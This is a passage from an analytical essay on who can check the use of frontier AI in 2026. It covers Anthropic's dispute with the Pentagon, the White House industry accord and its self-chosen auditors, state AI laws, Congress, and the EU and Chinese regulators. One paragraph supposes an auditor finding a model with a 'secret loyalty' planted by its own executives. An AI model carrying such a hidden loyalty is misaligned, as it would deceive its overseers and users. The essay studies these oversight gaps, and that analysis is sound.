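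Some supporters of the government's position also object to a private veto on democratic grounds. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses AI. This argument is strongest when the law already covers the dangerous uses, but Anthropic complained that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology.

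Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. It told the court that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and would cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Yet the company's valuation rose while Lin's order protected it, and it sold shares to the public in November. The director of a single national AI project would have had no other customers, and the president might have been able to dismiss the director at will. A director who resigned in protest could not have taken the models along.

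Competitors also gave Anthropic some support. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain label, and asked it to offer all AI companies the terms OpenAI had received. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Anthropic's favour, as did four technology trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. OpenAI was in much the same position as the favoured player in Cason and Mui's experiments, whose promise to resist mattered more than the victim's. Its objection to the punishment may have helped defend Anthropic's right to refuse, but it did nothing to make the refusal effective, because OpenAI accepted the work.

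The government's freedom to replace Anthropic had a limit too. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by June federal agencies were eager for the model and were waiting for the White House to tell them whether they could have it. A supplier keeps some influence while it has something its competitors lack, but that influence is an unreliable safeguard because it disappears when another company catches up.

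The two views are compatible because they concern different dangers. Having several suppliers protected the Pentagon from dependence on one company and helped Anthropic survive a quarrel with the president. It did not keep the military from using AI in ways that one of its suppliers opposed. A limit that applied to every supplier would do that, and it could come from the companies agreeing to refuse the same uses or from Congress passing a law.

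### The White House accord and the task force

The government has considerable influence over whether the companies can agree on anything. On 29 September 2026, some 20 executives and investors, including Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, met Trump at the White House. They and Trump signed a voluntary commitment that its supporters called "morally binding".

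Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes a document whose main terms encourage companies to adopt internal controls during training, form teams that prevent unintended intrusions by their AI, and hire outside auditors. Each auditor would report to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg explained was the company's own board. The company therefore chooses and pays the auditor and receives the findings. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. An auditor who discovered that a model had a secret loyalty could warn the directors but could not stop anyone from using the model. If the directors or the chief executive had ordered the secret loyalty, the warning would go to the people responsible.

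The commitment also appears to resolve AI companies' complaint that competition law kept them from coordinating on safety. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the document gives federal approval for regular meetings at which they can set safety standards. But the morning after the signing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had attended it, revealed that his agency had opened an investigation several weeks earlier into possible harms to consumers. Its targets included several of the signatories.

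On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to manage the government's relations with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Ferguson is a member. Every member who holds an executive post depends on the president for that post, and a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he created it. The group may help agencies coordinate, but its members are badly placed to stop the president from misusing AI himself.

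Austin thinks the administration could permit the coordination it likes and threaten to enforce competition law against the rest. Shortly before the lunch, Trump had warned the companies that he would use the government's criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow AI development. This sequence does not prove that Ferguson opened his investigation to pressure anyone, since protecting consumers is part of the FTC's job. But the arrangement would be a problem even if everyone had good intentions, because the official who can challenge meetings between AI companies now serves at the president's pleasure and sits on his task force. Companies could probably meet safely to agree on tests, but they would have reason to worry if they met to refuse an order from the president.

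OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. They have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' body works only because the SEC oversees it, and the new authority would have no such supervisor. A supervisor like the SEC would make the companies more accountable, but it would do less to restrain a president, who since the ruling in Slaughter's case can probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners.

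### States and the next Congress

American states are more independent of the president than any federal regulator is. Voters in each state elect their governor and legislators, and the president cannot dismiss these officials. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can sue violators without the federal government's permission.

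The federal government has tried to override such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to one. In an executive order in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome, and sought to deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them.

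An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Trump needs Congress to override it or a court to strike it down, and in October 2026 Austin was still writing that Congress had left a vacuum in AI policy. The states are therefore protected as long as Congress and the courts do not side with the president. But he can also withhold money from one state at a time. A state that gives in gets its money back and leaves the others with one ally fewer. A rich state such as California can forgo the money and keep its law, and developers that want to sell there have to obey it whatever other states decide.

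Supporters of an override reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones, and could contradict one another. A single federal law could avoid this and still protect the public if it set strong standards and let state attorneys general enforce them. Overriding state laws without setting new standards would remove the most independent regulators and leave the companies to regulate themselves.

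The states' main weakness is that the Constitution generally prevents them from regulating the federal government's own operations. California can require a developer to report an incident, but it cannot forbid the army to use the developer's model. The states are the bodies that Trump finds hardest to control, but they have little authority over the AI systems he commands. This makes them less useful against a president who seeks power than against a company.

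Congress does have authority over those systems. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president. Without his agreement, either house can then block a new attempt to override state laws, and committees in either can demand documents and testimony from officials and AI companies. The Senate can also refuse to confirm his nominees, which the Congressional Research Service notes can leave a commission with too few members to act if the law sets a minimum.

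Congress will find it harder to impose new limits. A law that prohibited AI surveillance of Americans, or required human control of autonomous weapons, would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Congress could attach the limit to a defence or spending bill he wanted to sign. Such a law would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could no longer get around the limit by switching companies. It would also change what "all lawful uses" means in the contracts those companies have already signed.

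The majority's independence may not last either. A future president whose party controlled both houses might face much less scrutiny, even if Congress's formal powers stayed the same. Separating Congress from the president restrains the president most when the supporters of each want different things, which is the conflict of ambitions that Madison relied on.

### Many regulators in Europe and China

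The European Union's AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and authorities in the 27 member countries. The Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, impose fines and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. National authorities supervise most of the systems that businesses and public bodies build for particular uses, such as choosing job applicants.

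Several Chinese bodies also share the regulation of AI. Seven jointly issued the country's rules for generative AI services in 2023, and four issued rules for labelling AI-generated content in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the ministries responsible for industry and the police took part in both. The people who control these agencies are much less divided than the agencies themselves, so counting agencies overstates how divided China's system is.

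| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who can remove them | What it can stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Member governments and the European Parliament | Mainly the Parliament, by a two-thirds vote against the whole Commission | A general-purpose model that breaks the AI Act |
| Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, one of the country's AI authorities | The prime minister | The prime minister | An unlawful AI system on the Italian market |
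| Cyberspace Administration of China | The Communist Party leadership | The Communist Party leadership | An AI service offered to the Chinese public |

No single European government can dismiss the Commission, and EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. The European Parliament and the member governments together adopt the budget that funds it. A prime minister who took control of every agency in his own country would still face a regulator in Brussels that he did not appoint and could not close. The EU's division of authority therefore protects better against concentration of power than the same number of agencies under one government would.

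The national authorities are less secure. The AI Act requires them to work independently and impartially, but each country decides which bodies do the job. Italy gave the work to an agency whose head the government can replace. The Commission can take a country to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking the Act, but that takes time. At the end of 2011, Hungary abolished the office of its data protection commissioner, more than two years before his term was due to end. The court ruled that this violated EU law in April 2014, a few months before his term would have ended.

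Constantin points out that the AI Act also does not cover defence. If a European army demanded that its AI supplier drop all limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, neither the Commission nor a national AI authority could use the Act to block the demand. The supplier would have to rely on its contract, national courts and parliament, much as Anthropic had to rely on American courts. The EU's divided system therefore protects people better from companies than from their own armed forces.

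Division does sometimes affect policy in China. The Cyberspace Administration published the first draft of the generative AI rules alone in April 2023, and that draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. Six other bodies joined in issuing the final version, which required only that developers take effective steps to improve the data. Ministries that wanted the industry to grow may well have pushed for the change. Disagreements like this can prevent bad rules or protect companies from an overzealous agency.

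They do not give any of the seven bodies power over the party leadership. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping heads, and the party controls who holds senior posts in every ministry. The courts also accept the party's leadership, so a company that refused an order would have no judge like Lin to turn to. If Xi wanted to use a frontier model against his opponents, a ministry might delay him or advise against it, but none could lawfully forbid it.

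China's draft export controls on AI technologies, which the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026, have the same structure. Officials will decide which technologies stay on the list. AI developers can comment on the draft, and other ministries can argue for exceptions. The party leadership settles any disagreements among them, and no court or opposition party can overrule it.
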